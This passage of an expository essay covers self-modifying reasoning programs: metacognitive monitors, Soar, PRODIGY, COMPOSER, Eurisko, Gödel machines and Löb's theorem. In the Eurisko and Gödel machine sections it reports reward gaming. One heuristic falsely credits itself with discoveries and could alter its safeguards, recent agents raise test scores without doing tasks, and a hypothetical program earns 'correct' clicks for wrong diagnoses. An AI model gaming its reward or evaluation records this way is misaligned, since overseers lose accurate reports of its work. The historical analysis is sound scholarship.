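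The baseline was the same learner without a monitor. It kept learning, so it could adapt, but it did worse after larger changes (correlation −0.85). When three expected rewards in a row failed to appear, the simplest monitor discarded everything the learner had learned. A more sensitive monitor also reacted to long waits between rewards and to drops in average reward. Other versions explored more instead of starting again.

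| Version | Response after three anomalies | Performance after the change | Performance in the last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple | Starts again | 0.545 | Not reported |
| Sensitive | Starts again | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | Acts randomly 80% of the time for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | Starts at 80% random actions and returns to 5% over 2,000 moves | 0.526 | 0.66 |
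| Sophisticated | Starts again or explores more, depending on severity | 0.567 | Not reported |

The sophisticated monitor scored each anomaly for severity. If the scores of three anomalies totaled more than 7, the program started again. Otherwise, it explored more for a while. For example, three unusually long waits totaled 6, so they led only to more exploration.

The sophisticated version performed about 7% better than the learner without a monitor. Some of this advantage may be specific to the test, because the researchers designed this version after seeing how the simpler versions performed on the same changes. The ranking depends on how long the test lasts. Steady exploration had the lowest average but the best reported performance at the end. If its lead in the last 2,000 moves had continued, its average would have passed that of the learner without a monitor after about 2,000 more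 moves.

These responses are not clear cases of a lasting change in control strategy. Starting again erases the program's estimates of which actions lead to rewards, but those estimates are mostly domain knowledge. The extra exploration is temporary, and the program's method of learning stays the same. Anderson and Perlis describe a more lasting change in a navigation program, which recorded its collisions and used them to retrain its neural network.

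### False alarms

A monitor can also react when nothing has changed. The sensitive version sometimes discarded three or four sets of learned values in a single run, although the rewards had changed only once.

This problem is probably worse where outcomes are noisy. Rewards on the grid always had their stated value, but the clinic program would make some wrong diagnoses even in a stable town. If it is right 90% of the time, it will make three errors in a row about once every 1,100 patients by chance. If its accuracy falls to 70%, it will make three in a row after about 50 patients. Waiting for four errors in a row would make false alarms ten times rarer, but the program would then need about 175 patients to detect the same fall.

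Anderson and colleagues give a condition for when a monitor improves performance, leaving aside the resources it uses:

$$D \times V > F \times I$$

D is the number of real changes the monitor detects, V is the average benefit of responding to one, F is the number of false alarms, and I is the average loss from each. Suppose a timely restart gains the clinic program 200 correct diagnoses, and an unnecessary one loses 50. With a false alarm every 1,100 patients, the monitor's gains offset its losses only if it detects a real change at least once every 4,400 patients. A gentler response than a restart would lower the required frequency.

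*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) proposes a learner that monitors its own stability, restricts learning when the process seems unreliable, and eases the restriction once the process seems reliable again. A false alarm would delay the learner without erasing what it had already learned.

### Wrong diagnoses

The loop needs expectations about the program's own performance, which the grid learner took from its recent averages. Choosing a response also requires diagnosing the failure, which was harder. When a reward and a penalty swapped places, the sophisticated monitor sometimes did worse than the sensitive one. The program had learned to avoid the corner with the penalty, so it rarely found the new reward there. Even from an adjacent square, it would step into that corner at random only about once in 80 moves. Because the strategy being evaluated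 limited the evidence in this way, the monitor could underestimate the change and choose more exploration when it should have started again.

For the same reason, a performance monitor can miss an opportunity. If a large reward appears in a part of the grid that the program avoids, the program's results don't get worse, so the monitor detects nothing.

Anderson and Perlis argue that a program can do better just by noticing that something is wrong, even if it can't tell what. The simple monitor's result supports this, since it raised performance from 0.530 to 0.545 without any diagnosis. The sophisticated monitor raised it further, to 0.567. Judging severity may account for much of that further rise, but the sophisticated monitor also waited 2,000 moves after each response before making another, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

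None of these monitors could identify a faulty inference rule. The clinic program could get closer by replaying its mistakes overnight. If it missed a pneumonia, it could run the case again for two seconds, long enough to try all 40 rules. If it then got the right answer, the rules were probably in the wrong order. If it was still wrong, a rule may be missing or too weak, or the program may have deleted a fact it needed. It could test the last possibility by restoring the fact from the clinic's records, if they still contain it. A single case could mislead it, though, because moving a rule up for one patient can push rules that the next patient needs past the time limit.

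### Did any program change its inference rules?

Anderson and Perlis list changing the rules of inference among the alterations a program might make to itself, but none of the experiments in the 2005 and 2006 papers includes such a change. Besides the grid learner and the navigation program, the papers describe a dialogue system that controls trains. When a user asks it to send "the Metro" to Boston, it detects that the word is unfamiliar and asks what it means. It then learns that "Metro" is another name for the Metroliner, which is new domain knowledge. It can also learn a new command if the user can explain that command using ones the system already has.

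The module that runs the loop doesn't adapt either. Its lists of anomalies and responses can grow with experience, but Anderson and Perlis describe a system in which almost everything except the module itself may change. They call the possibility of training the module "intriguing" and leave it for other work.

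## Programs that write their own reasoning rules

Soar, PRODIGY and Eurisko, three AI programs from the 1970s and 1980s, wrote new rules for themselves. Soar and PRODIGY derived theirs mainly from knowledge they already had, so the new rules mostly saved time. Eurisko varied its rules by trial and error, and at first it could edit all its own code, including the code that judged the results.

### How Soar turns a solved problem into a rule

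Soar is a general problem-solving program that John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell developed in the 1980s. It uses if-then rules to choose one action at a time. If the rules don't settle on an action, Soar has reached an impasse. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) explains that Soar then adds a "substate" to its working memory. The substate records the reason for the impasse and gives Soar a place to reason about it. In chess, for example, Soar can try each possible move on an internal copy of the board and compare the results. Certain features mark the copy as imaginary, so Soar doesn't confuse it with the real board.

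When Soar resolves the impasse, it writes a new rule, a process its designers call chunking. Soar works backwards from the result to the facts it depended on that were already present before the impasse. Those facts become the conditions of the new rule, and the result becomes its conclusion. Soar also replaces particular objects with variables so that the rule covers similar cases. The next time such a case arises, the rule applies at once and there is no impasse.

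Suppose the clinic program works this way and can't choose between a chest X-ray and a blood test for a patient with a cough and low blood oxygen. In a substate, it simulates the possible results of both tests and finds that only the X-ray would distinguish between the two most likely diseases. It then writes a rule that puts the X-ray first for any patient with a cough and low blood oxygen. The rule leaves out the patient's name and sprained ankle because the reasoning didn't use them.

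To do this, Soar needs only one fact about itself, that its current rules did not settle the choice. But the new rule is only as good as the reasoning that produced it, and it removes the impasse that would have made Soar reason about the choice again. Tambe and Rosenbloom's *On the Masking Effect* describes a related problem, in which a learned rule can supply a solution so readily that the program misses a better one its original reasoning could have found. If a chunk sent the clinic program straight to one treatment, the program would skip the comparison that might have favoured another.

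Chunking can greatly change Soar's control strategy over time, but it doesn't change Soar's architecture, which includes the cycle that matches rules and selects actions, the procedure that creates substates, and chunking itself. Soar therefore can't use chunking to change how chunking picks a rule's conditions.

### When a new rule wastes time

Each rule a program adds is another it has to check. In the 1980s, Steven Minton studied this extra work in PRODIGY, a program that plans sequences of actions. Zito-Wolf (1991) describes how PRODIGY learns in a review of Minton's book, both titled *Learning Search Control Knowledge*. While searching for a plan, PRODIGY must choose which partial plan to extend, which goal to pursue, which action to use and which objects to use it on. It learns rules for selecting, rejecting or preferring particular options.

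PRODIGY writes a rule by proving why a choice from a problem it has worked on succeeded, failed or undid earlier progress. The conditions that the proof relied on become the rule's conditions. Minton and Carbonell explain in *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules* that the proof uses a description of PRODIGY's own problem solver as well as one of the subject area, so PRODIGY has detailed knowledge of itself. Zito-Wolf points out that a program is a good subject for this kind of learning because people designed it and can describe its behaviour in axioms.

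A rule with a sound proof can still be a bad one to keep. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, wrote that the total benefit of applying control knowledge must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. The University of Minnesota Duluth's *Explanation-Based Learning (EBL)*, a set of lecture notes, gives Minton's test as

$$\text{utility} = (\text{average saving} \times \text{frequency of use}) - \text{average matching cost}$$

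The average saving is the time a rule saves when it applies, and the matching cost is the time it takes to check the rule's conditions. The program spends this checking time whether or not the rule applies.

Suppose a rule saves 40 milliseconds in 5% of cases and takes 3 milliseconds to check each time. Its utility is 40 × 0.05 − 3 = −1, so it slows the program by a millisecond on average, even if its advice is always right. It would break even if it applied in 7.5% of cases, or if checking took only 2 milliseconds. Fifty such rules would slow the clinic program by 50 milliseconds per question, the time it needs to try one of its medical rules.

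PRODIGY first simplifies each new rule so that it takes less time to check. It then monitors the rule in use and discards it if checking it takes more time than the rule is estimated to save. Typically, PRODIGY keeps only about 20% of the rules.

Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY was consistently two to three times faster with its learned rules than without them, and nearly as fast as with rules that people had written. Both the simplification and the utility test were essential to this result. Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or conflicts between goals, although PRODIGY's method of selecting examples may have disadvantaged learning from success.

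*Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 1994) reports later runs on Minton's problem sets. Each set had about 100 problems, and PRODIGY had up to 150 seconds to solve each one. The table gives the total time in seconds, with the number of unsolved problems in brackets.

| Problems | No control rules | PRODIGY's learned rules | STATIC's rules | Rules written by people |
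|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 2,182 (12) | 139 (0) | 47 (0) | 46 (0) |
| Robot and rooms | 4,347 (18) | 292 (0) | 226 (0) | 193 (0) |
| Scheduling | 4,391 (23) | 1,262 (6) | 685 (1) | 948 (4) |

In these runs, the learned rules cut the total time by a factor of 3.5 to 16. A few very hard problems may partly explain the larger factors. In block stacking, the 12 unsolved problems account for 1,800 of the 2,182 seconds that PRODIGY took without rules.

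The program STATIC writes control rules by analysing the description of a type of problem, without solving any examples. It did at least as well as PRODIGY's learning on all three sets, so a program didn't need experience to find good rules for these problems. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni argues that PRODIGY's success depended on finding explanations that are not recursive. An explanation is recursive if it repeats the same kind of step inside itself. For example, to free the bottom block of a tower, the robot must first move the block above it, which requires moving the block above that. A rule learned from a tower of three blocks might then apply only to towers of three. In *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge*, Etzioni and Minton also concluded that PRODIGY's method often keeps irrelevant features of its examples, which makes its rules too narrow.

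### Testing rules that interact

PRODIGY's utility test can accept bad rules. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, identified two reasons. PRODIGY estimates a rule's average saving from a single example, and it treats rules as if they didn't affect each other. As a result, learning could make the planner up to ten times slower.

Suppose two rules each prevent the same 40-millisecond detour, which comes up in 20% of cases, and each takes 3 milliseconds to check. Preventing the detour saves 8 milliseconds on average, so either rule alone gives a net saving of 5. Using both gives a net saving of only 2, because checking them takes 6 milliseconds and the second rule prevents nothing more. A program that added their separate net savings would overestimate the total at 10 milliseconds. It should keep only one of the rules.

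Gratch and DeJong's program, COMPOSER, handles this by adding one rule at a time. It checks the conditions of each candidate rule and records what the rule would have saved, but doesn't let the rule affect the search. COMPOSER adopts a candidate once the evidence for it is statistically strong enough. It then discards its statistics on the other candidates, because their value depends on which rules are already in use. In the example, it would adopt one rule and then measure a 3-millisecond loss from adding the other.

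Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with PRODIGY's test and three other methods in three domains, using 100 training problems. COMPOSER produced the fastest planner in every domain. In one domain, no rule seemed to help, and COMPOSER adopted none, while PRODIGY's test kept a time-consuming rule that made the planner slower.

This reliability takes time, because COMPOSER gets no benefit from candidate rules while it checks them. By the usual statistical approximation, it would need about 200 problems to be 90% confident that the rule that loses a millisecond is harmful. A method with stronger guarantees against mistakes adopted no rules within the 100 training problems. A bounded reasoner may therefore do better with a test that sometimes makes mistakes.

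### Shortcuts and new conclusions

The rules that PRODIGY learns shorten reasoning it could already do. In a simple example from the University of Minnesota Duluth, a program is given the rules that people like anyone they know who is nice, that animate beings know themselves, that humans are animate and that happy people are nice. From the facts that John is human, happy and male, it can prove in four steps that John likes himself. It can then generalise the proof into a single rule that any happy human likes himself or herself. The rule leaves out John's sex because the proof didn't use it.

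With unlimited time, a program with this rule could prove nothing that it couldn't prove before. With limited time, the rule may make a difference. Let Cn(R) be everything that follows from the program's facts by the rules R, and let Cn with subscript c be what the program can derive at a total cost of at most c. If s is a shortcut, then

$$\mathrm{Cn}(R\cup\{s\})=\mathrm{Cn}(R),\qquad \text{but } \mathrm{Cn}_c(R\cup\{s\}) \text{ may differ from } \mathrm{Cn}_c(R)$$

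If each step takes one unit of time and the program has only three, it can't conclude that John likes himself until it has the shortcut. But if it also has to check the shortcut for everyone it reasons about, it may no longer have time to reach some other conclusions.

Solaki's *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (2021) develops logics for reasoners with limited resources. Standard epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its knowledge. In Solaki's logics, each deductive step is an explicit event that takes cognitive effort, and the reasoner can take only the steps its resources allow. The thesis also covers learning and forgetting rules.

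A simplified model shows how these changes differ. Let the reasoner's state be its beliefs B, its rules R and its remaining capacity c. It can apply a rule r from R if it believes the premises and the rule's cost k is no more than c. The possible changes are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{apply } r:&\quad (B,R,c)\to(B\cup\{\text{conclusion}\},\,R,\,c-k)\\
\text{learn } r:&\quad (B,R,c)\to(B,\,R\cup\{r\},\,c)\\
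\text{forget } r:&\quad (B,R,c)\to(B,\,R\setminus\{r\},\,c)
\end{aligned}$$

A reasoner that forgets a rule keeps the conclusions it drew from that rule, even if it can no longer derive them. A doctor may similarly remember that two drugs are dangerous together but not why. In this model, learning a rule never does any harm, because only applying a rule uses the reasoner's resources. Minton's test shows what changes when checking rules uses resources too.

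Other rules, such as the clinic program's new pneumonia rule, license conclusions that the reasoner could never have reached before. (A formal theory becomes stronger in the same way when it gains an axiom it couldn't prove, which matters for the Gödel machine.)

Such a rule needs a different acceptance test. The program can test a shortcut by timing it, since it already has a proof that the shortcut is correct. To accept the pneumonia rule, it needs evidence from patients or an expert's word. Zito-Wolf notes that PRODIGY can't learn rules of this kind, because it has to prove each new rule from a theory it assumes is complete and correct.

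### Eurisko and the heuristics that edited heuristics

Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976 to find rules that a program could not derive from its existing knowledge. His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM did well at first, but it had no way to develop new heuristics suited to the new areas of mathematics it reached. Lenat wanted Eurisko to discover heuristics the way AM had discovered mathematical concepts.

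Eurisko stored each heuristic as an object with named slots. Some slots held the heuristic's conditions and actions, and others held information about it, such as its origin and past results. Mathematical concepts and spaceship designs had the same format, so a heuristic that could edit a design could also edit another heuristic. For example, one heuristic was to make specialised versions of any operation that was only occasionally useful. Because heuristics are also operations, it applied to other heuristics and even to itself.

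Each object also had a "worth", a number up to about 1,000. Eurisko kept a list of possible tasks and gave priority to those that involved objects of high worth. When it made a valuable discovery, it raised the worth of the heuristics that had contributed. Worth therefore measured how good a heuristic was and helped determine how much time Eurisko spent on it.

Eurisko became famous for its success in Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which players design a fleet of space warships within a fixed budget and then fight battles under a long set of rules. Lenat gave Eurisko the rules, and it designed fleets, simulated battles between them and looked for general lessons in the results. In 1981, it won the United States championship with 96 ships, 75 of them of a single type. Most were stationary and lightly armoured, with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, but Eurisko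 won again in 1982 with much the same strategy, after discovering that a fleet could destroy its own ships. The organisers then said they would end the competition if Eurisko won a third time, and Lenat withdrew the program.

Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results between runs and removed ideas that looked bad. He credited himself with about 60% of the first win and Eurisko with about 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. His involvement makes the contests weak evidence that self-modification worked. Eurisko might have done nearly as well with fixed heuristics, a good battle simulator and Lenat's advice. To find out, Lenat would have had to run it with and without the heuristics it had learned, as Minton later did with PRODIGY.

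### A heuristic that claimed credit

In 1983, Lenat reported that one of the first heuristics Eurisko created had quickly reached a worth of 999. He couldn't see why at first. When he monitored it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers, so Eurisko rewarded it for work that other heuristics had done.

The rule for crediting discoverers hadn't changed, and Eurisko was applying it correctly, but the heuristic had corrupted the record that the rule used. Protecting only the rule would therefore not have solved the problem. The error could also compound, since a higher worth would bring the heuristic more attention and more opportunities to credit itself.

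Lenat found this kind of manipulation hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics had access to all of its code and could alter any ordinary safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small part of the system into protected code that the rest could not modify. Without changing that code, a heuristic might still gain undeserved worth by producing many trivial conjectures that happen to score well, much as some recent AI agents have raised their test scores without doing the intended task.

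In another failure, Eurisko produced a heuristic under which all machine-made heuristics were bad and should be deleted. Luckily, this heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko deleted it before it could do much damage.

### How much did the representation contribute?

Lenat and John Seely Brown argued in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the programming language in which it represented concepts. AM created new concepts by making small changes to short Lisp programs, and for mathematical concepts these changes often produced something meaningful. For example, one program tests whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then applying the same test to the rest. If AM removes the comparison of first items, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number.

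The same method failed for heuristics. A heuristic written directly in Lisp was a long piece of code, and small changes to it almost always produced something useless. Lenat later said that nothing good came out of Eurisko for the first five years. He then adopted the format with dozens of named slots, and small changes began to produce sensible variants. For instance, changing one slot could make a heuristic apply to a wider range of problems without altering its action.

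By this account, Eurisko needed a good representation to succeed. Lenat and Brown used a similar method of small changes in both cases, and it worked only when the format suited the subject. Lenat and his colleagues did much of the work of finding that format, so part of Eurisko's apparent skill at inventing heuristics came from them. The comparison doesn't measure exactly how large that part was, because Lenat also improved the heuristics and chose which results to pursue.

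The share of rule changes that are useful can have a very large effect on how quickly a bounded reasoner improves. Suppose each change takes an hour to test. If one change in ten is useful, the reasoner finds a useful change every ten hours on average. If only one in 10,000 is useful, finding one takes more than a year on average.

### Learning rules without reading them

Laird and colleagues propose a much more restricted form of self-knowledge than Eurisko had. They would add metacognition, or reasoning about one's own thinking, to the Common Model of Cognition, a general description of human-like minds that draws on Soar and similar systems. The agent would reason about itself without a separate supervisory module, using the same rules and cycle it uses for everything else, as long as information about its own processing was available in working memory.

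The proposal adds three sources of such information. Each module would report its current state, such as whether a memory search had failed or how familiar a word seemed. An episodic memory would let the agent recall the sequence of steps in its past reasoning. The agent could also imagine past or future situations without confusing them with the present, as Soar already can in its substates.

In one example, a one-armed robot puts leftovers into a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for every item. Its instructor tells it to do better but doesn't say which action to change. The robot recalls what it did and notices that it kept closing the door only to open it again. It then imagines having just stored an item while others remain, and stops itself from closing the door. Its ordinary learning mechanism turns this decision into a lasting rule.

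The agent cannot inspect the rules in its long-term memory and can learn about them only from their effects, in the way people learn that they are bad at remembering names. Laird and colleagues accept that this makes self-knowledge incomplete but argue that it keeps processing efficient and fits what is known about memory in the brain. They give examples but report no experiment, so it remains unclear how well an agent could find faulty rules this way.

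This design would prevent the direct form of Eurisko's credit failure. A rule can change only working memory, while fixed learning mechanisms update the long-term memories, so no rule could rewrite its own record in long-term memory. A rule could still distort learning indirectly by marking every task in working memory as a success. If learning relied on that mark, the agent would strengthen whatever it had just done.

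## The Gödel machine, which changes itself only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the code that decides whether to accept a rewrite. Eurisko initially had the same freedom, and one of its heuristics credited itself with discoveries it hadn't made. As a safeguard, the Gödel machine changes itself only after proving, from axioms about itself and its surroundings, that changing now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for a better change. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed statements about their own provability.

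### What the machine starts with

Two routines share the machine's time. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary problem solver, such as the clinic program. The other searches for proofs. The usual measure of utility is expected future reward:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the end of the machine's life, s is the content of its memory, Env is the state of the environment, and μ is a probability distribution over how the environment might respond. The designer could choose another formula, such as one for the worst-case reward.

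The proofs start from axioms on several subjects.

| Subject of the axioms | What they describe | Example for the clinic program |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | How long it takes to match a rule to the facts |
| Initial state | The code and data in memory at the start | The 40 rules and their order |
| Environment | Which inputs may follow which outputs | The possible shares of patients with influenza |
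| Reward and utility | What counts as success and what computation costs | One point for each correct diagnosis |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of text | The rules for calculating an average |

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because it can include instructions for printing its own text. The Gödel machine can also read part of its memory and add the result to a proof as a theorem with a time stamp. This doesn't work for values that change while the machine reads them, so it has to deduce those from its code or do without them. PRODIGY had a description of its own problem solver, while the Gödel machine has one of all its software and hardware.

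### From a proof to a rewrite

The searcher runs short programs that write proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A technique can add an axiom to the current proof, apply an inference rule to earlier theorems, or add an observation of the memory. It has no way to insert an invalid step. It can also nominate a piece of code, called *switchprog*, as a candidate rewrite. The machine then needs a proof of a "target theorem" of this form:

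$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

The left side is the expected utility if the machine runs *switchprog* at time t₁. The right side is the expected utility if it keeps its present program, which would continue searching for alternatives. When the searcher proves such a theorem, a checking routine confirms that t₁ has not passed, sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁, and hands control to *switchprog*.

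The searcher works in phases. In phase i, it runs every technique w whose assigned probability P(w) is at least 2^(−i), for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. Longer techniques have lower probabilities and get less time. If technique w finds a proof in f steps, the search takes at most a constant times f steps, but the constant is roughly 1/P(w) and can be huge. Suppose a technique needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, and the machine runs a billion steps a second. The search could take up to 26 days if the technique is 40 bits long, and up to 75,000 years if it is 60 bits long.

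### What the optimality theorem guarantees

By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, immediately making any rewrite that passes this test has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

Suppose the clinic program has 1,000 days left and finds change A, which gains one correct diagnosis a day. If it kept searching, on day 100 it would find change B, which gains three a day. If A erased the searcher, switching would gain 1,000 diagnoses and waiting would gain 2,700, so the target theorem would be false. If A left the searcher alone and B later replaced A, switching would gain 100 + 2,700 = 2,800, and the target theorem would be true. The program could prove this without knowing about B, by proving that A leaves later searching unchanged and gains something in the meantime.

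"Global" here is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the initial searcher and the remaining resources. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the rewritten program will be the best possible. Consistency is also a weak requirement, because axioms under which no patient has tuberculosis can be consistent, and the program might prove from them that it should delete its tuberculosis rules. For a rewrite to be good in the actual clinic, the axioms must also be true in the respects the proof relies on.

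*Switchprog* may overwrite the searcher, the checking routine and the axioms, but not parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. The machine might give the searcher less time, or replace its axioms with theorems it has derived from them. If the greatest reward came from repeating one simple action forever, the machine might delete the searcher. It may also replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the current one. Schmidhuber points out that this rules out a bogus function that predicts reward without grounds.

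The record of rewards is less secure. If the clinic's staff award a point by clicking "correct" and the utility function counts clicks, the program could prove that getting clicks for wrong diagnoses is useful. The proof would be valid and the utility function unchanged. As in Eurisko, the weak point would be the information the criterion uses.

### What a bounded reasoner loses

A useful change may have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent theory with computable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of these could be target theorems. Other changes have proofs too long to find in time. Schmidhuber accepts both limits but argues that humans can't do much either if no proof exists. His claim seems too strong, because people often make good changes without a proof. The clinic's technician might shorten a half-life after a run of bad diagnoses and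 turn out to be right.

Wang's objection, that a reasoner short of knowledge cannot be sure a change will help, is only partly right about this design. The machine doesn't have to be sure of the outcome, only of the expected value given its axioms. With suitable axioms about probability, it could prove from 6,000 test cases that a new rule has higher expected accuracy. The proof would depend on an unproven axiom about how future patients resemble past ones. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a more general problem. An agent that is part of its environment has to rely on a model that fits inside that environment, so it can't represent everything in full detail. A real machine's axioms about its environment would therefore have to simplify, which could make them false, or allow for a wide range of possibilities, which could make them too weak to prove anything useful.

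Small changes are often easier to justify than large ones. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine has no time to plan the best route, but it may easily prove that leaving now is at least as good as staying. This example uses a relaxed version of the test, which a rewrite passes if it is no worse than waiting.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no acceptance test can always finish, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any test that always finishes, there is a program that runs the test on itself, then fails at its task if the test accepts it and succeeds if the test rejects it, so either answer is wrong. The result also holds for randomized tests, even if they only have to be right two thirds of the time. The Gödel machine is incomplete. If its axioms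 are true, it never accepts a harmful rewrite, but it may search forever without accepting a good one.

Moser and colleagues note that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Schmidhuber had already replied to Rice's theorem that a machine with a limited life has to deal with only a limited number of events. The newer work partly supports this reply. A test that runs a fixed number of candidates for a fixed time each can find an improvement whenever one exists, as measured by the score within that time. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this limited score rises at every step while the true score falls.

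Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. In 2011, Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber proposed refinements to the design, based on their experience building a virtual machine to run an implementation in self-referential code. That work dealt with how a running program can inspect and change itself, which the proof search requires, but it did not show that the search finds useful rewrites of a realistic program. Schmidhuber's original paper left open which theorems a designer should supply as axioms so that the searcher need not prove them. Recent systems named after the Gödel machine mostly use tests in place of proofs.

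### New inference rules that add no theorems

A Gödel machine could also rewrite the inference rules that its searcher uses. The safest rule to add is an admissible one, which adds no theorems because the theory already proves the rule's conclusion whenever it proves the premises. PRODIGY's shortcuts were admissible because each one replaced a fixed series of steps.

An admissible rule can make proofs much shorter. In 1935, the logician Gerhard Gentzen showed that the "cut" rule, which lets a proof use a lemma, is admissible in his system of logic. Every proof with lemmas can be turned into one without them, but the new proof may repeat the work behind each lemma many times, and in the worst case its length grows as a tower of exponentials.

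To accept an admissible rule, the machine can prove that a procedure exists for converting every proof that uses the rule into one that doesn't. This shows that the rule is as reliable as the machine's present theory, without the machine having to prove that the theory is true. The rule might still waste time, as many of PRODIGY's rules did, so the target theorem must account for the time the searcher spends trying it.

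### Rules that strengthen the theory

A reflection principle is the claim that whatever a theory proves is true. For a theory T, it adds the following axiom for every statement φ, where □φ means "T proves φ":

$$\Box\varphi \to \varphi$$

If φ is "0 = 1", the axiom implies that T does not prove 0 = 1, so T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T with enough arithmetic can't prove this, so reflection makes the theory stronger. (A weaker rule allows the step from □φ to φ only when T has already proved □φ. If T is right about what it can prove, this rule is admissible, and Rohit Parikh showed in 1971 that it can still shorten some proofs enormously.)

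Stronger theories can also have much shorter proofs of what the weaker theory already proves. Let G be the sentence "T has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10^100 symbols." If T had such a proof, T could also prove that the proof exists, and therefore that G is false. T would then prove both G and its negation, so if T is consistent, G is true. G can be proved in T by checking that each shorter string of symbols is not a proof of G, but its shortest proof in T must have at least 10^100 symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If we add the axiom that T is consistent, the argument in this paragraph proves G, and a fully formal version would still be vastly shorter.

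Gödel announced a general speed-up theorem in 1936. For suitable pairs of theories, and for any computable function f, some statement has a proof of length ℓ in the stronger theory but none shorter than f(ℓ) in the weaker one. A reasoner with limited time might therefore gain a lot from reflection. However, sentences like G are artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that proofs about influenza or faster code would become shorter. The machine also can't derive the new axioms from T, so someone has to accept them for another reason, such as understanding why the axioms of T are true.

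### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ:

$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box\varphi\to\varphi, \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". The proof uses three facts about provability. If T proves a statement, it also proves that it does. If T proves that it can prove both A → B and A, it also proves that it can prove B. And T proves that whatever is provable is provably provable. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is also a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. The argument is then

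$$\begin{aligned}
T&\vdash \Box\psi\to\Box(\Box\psi\to\varphi) && \text{since } \psi \text{ implies } \Box\psi\to\varphi\\
T&\vdash \Box\psi\to(\Box\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi) && \text{by distributing } \Box\\
T&\vdash \Box\psi\to\Box\varphi && \text{since } \Box\psi \text{ implies } \Box\Box\psi\\
T&\vdash \Box\psi\to\varphi && \text{by the assumption } \Box\varphi\to\varphi\\
T&\vdash \psi,\ \text{ so } T\vdash\Box\psi && \text{by the definition of } \psi\\
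T&\vdash \varphi && \text{from the last two lines}
\end{aligned}$$

Now suppose the clinic program gives a treatment only after proving in T that it is safe. It considers installing a successor that would follow the same policy with the same theory. To approve the successor in general, it would have to prove, for every treatment a,

$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(a)\to\text{Safe}(a)$$

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every treatment is safe, including a lethal dose of morphine. If the theorems of T are true, no such proof exists. The program has no reason to think the successor is worse than itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent in this position can't affirm that its own reasoning is sound even before the change.

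The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same conditions on □, so they become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences. It offers two logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic has to weaken one of the conditions or restrict self-reference, so the reasoner gives up some inferences about what it knows.

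### Rewrites that Löb's theorem allows

Löb's theorem rules out a general endorsement of T's future conclusions, but many particular rewrites don't need one. For example, before making a change, the program can prove that a new routine for matching rules to facts returns the same matches in less time, or that every entry in a fixed table of treatments is safe.

Schmidhuber's example is harder to assess. He suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of a subroutine of the proof searcher. The change might be easy to justify if it left more time for treating patients. But if its only benefit is that the machine finds rewrites sooner, the proof seems to need the premise that later rewrites will be good. The machine would accept those rewrites because it had proved target theorems, but it can't prove in general that the target theorems it proves are true.

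The program could also keep its old proof checker. A new searcher would then submit each proof to the checker and take no action by itself. Checking a proof usually takes far less time than finding it, so this arrangement suits a bounded reasoner. *Paradoxes of rational agency* observes that the problem becomes much harder if the second agent may act independently, and that preventing independent action could mean restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. The drawback is that the checker becomes part of the fixed core.

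A time limit only partly removes Löb's obstacle. For any particular limit, T can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof within that limit, because every proof that short can be checked. Checking them all by brute force would take longer than the successor's own search. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It applies when a reasoner wants a single argument that covers every sufficiently large limit.

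### Weaker successors and tiling agents

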